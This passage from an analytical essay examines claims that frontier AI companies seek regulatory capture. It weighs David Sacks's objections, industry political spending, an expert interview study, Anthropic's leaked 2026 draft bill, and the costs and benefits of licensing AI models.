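Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses. He predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and said the delay would handicap the United States against China. Sacks wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while Sacks himself thought it "too powerful to centralize". Howard made a similar argument in 2023.

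Amodei's examples mostly support him, but he overstated the first when he wrote that the two California measures "completely exempt" smaller companies. SB 53's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers also cover smaller frontier developers, and SB 1047 at first had no minimum training cost. The pacing proposal might not hurt the leaders as much as Amodei suggests. If they slowed down together, each could spend less on its next model without losing ground to the others, at least until the smaller companies caught up.

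The long queues Sacks described would be a problem under a license, but Anthropic's June proposal wouldn't make developers wait in a queue. In the same post, however, Amodei supported Demis Hassabis's ideas for a FINRA-like standards body, whose tests would eventually become mandatory before release, so Sacks had some basis for the comparison.

David Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's plan in July. By August 21 he was calling a FINRA for AI a "Trojan horse" that would start as self-regulation and become mandatory, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He also feared that it would disadvantage open models. Stigler's theory gives another reason to worry about this plan in particular, because the AI industry would fund the organization that tests new competitors.

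### What the companies paid for

Most of the known political money has been spent opposing licensing. If incumbents expected to profit from licensing, some of them should have been spending money to get it.

The largest fund is Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that began in August 2025 and reported raising $125 million that year. Its main donors include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. The group supports a single, light-touch national policy instead of separate state laws. Meta has its own committees and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

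Leading the Future's 2025 receipts and Meta's budget add up to $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's gift. The comparison is rough, because Public First Action has other donors and the figures predate most of the 2026 campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on direct federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, though Meta lobbies on many subjects besides AI safety.

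Andreessen Horowitz's donations fit the critics' theory fairly well, since the firm invests in startups and would have good reason to fight rules it expected to hurt them. Meta's spending is much harder to explain. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and could easily afford to comply, so under the theory it should welcome rules that burden smaller rivals.

The rest of the lobbying record is mixed. OpenAI and Microsoft had dropped their support for licensing by 2025, while Anthropic backed the state laws. Amodei wrote in August 2026 that six months earlier most of the industry had been trying to override all state regulation without replacing it with federal rules.

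*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, although the large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage. It also warns that lawyers, schools, hospitals and media companies, like AI companies, would try to influence a regulator, because they have businesses to protect from AI. A licensing agency might end up favoring them over the AI companies.

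### Capture can also mean weak rules

Sacks uses "regulatory capture" to mean strict rules that shut out competitors. Many experts worry more about lax rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy specialists. The specialists mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The study is small, came out before any of the state laws passed, and reports experts' opinions rather than measuring what companies achieved.

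The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026 involved both kinds of capture. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's June proposal had required only a "significant risk" of catastrophe, which didn't have to be imminent. The government might therefore be able to block a model that could help someone make a biological weapon next year under the June proposal, but not under the October draft.

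Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they already were. He thought Anthropic seemed to have put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Anthropic also said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that circulating a bill shows what a company would settle for.

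Sacks thought the draft would burden too many companies, and Hashim thought it would restrain Anthropic too little. Both could be right, because an incumbent would gain most from a law that combined a lot of fixed paperwork with a low safety standard. The paperwork would burden smaller companies more, and the standard would seldom stop the incumbent's own models. A demanding safety test with little paperwork would instead fall hardest on whichever company had the most dangerous model. In 2026 that was often Anthropic, which is also the only American developer known to have needed a government license to offer its models to some users.

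### Who gains, and whether the rule is good

A company can profit from a good rule. Kahn gives the example of food safety rules, which are probably easier for large restaurant chains to follow than for small ones. He thinks the public is still better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The airline board's rules also helped incumbents, but they gave travelers less competition and no extra safety. A rule can also hurt a powerful company and do little good, as the June export order did if the security experts who dismissed the Fable jailbreak were right.

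To judge a license, legislators would have to compare the harm it prevents with its full cost, including higher prices if fewer companies compete. Suppose that cost came to $500 million a year. The license would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a disaster that would do $200 billion in damage by a quarter of a percentage point. If the disaster would do only $1 billion in damage, the license would have to cut the chance by 50 percentage points, which is hardly plausible. The $500 million would already include any extra profit Anthropic or OpenAI made from higher prices.

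Evidence that a company would profit from its proposal is still a good reason to check the proposal carefully. Noah (2026) takes roughly this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supporting regulation but not wanting to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Legislators can also write rules that are harder for companies to capture. Anthropic itself suggests that the government could assign evaluators to developers at random and pay them from a common fund, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones. Government funding would also spare smaller companies a fixed cost.

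Provos's best objection to the proposal applies whoever profits from it. He accepts the case for precaution but thinks the law should control the physical steps between a model's advice and an attack, such as making DNA to order, because people who can't get one model will use another. If he is right, licensing models would be a poor safety measure even if Anthropic lost money on it.
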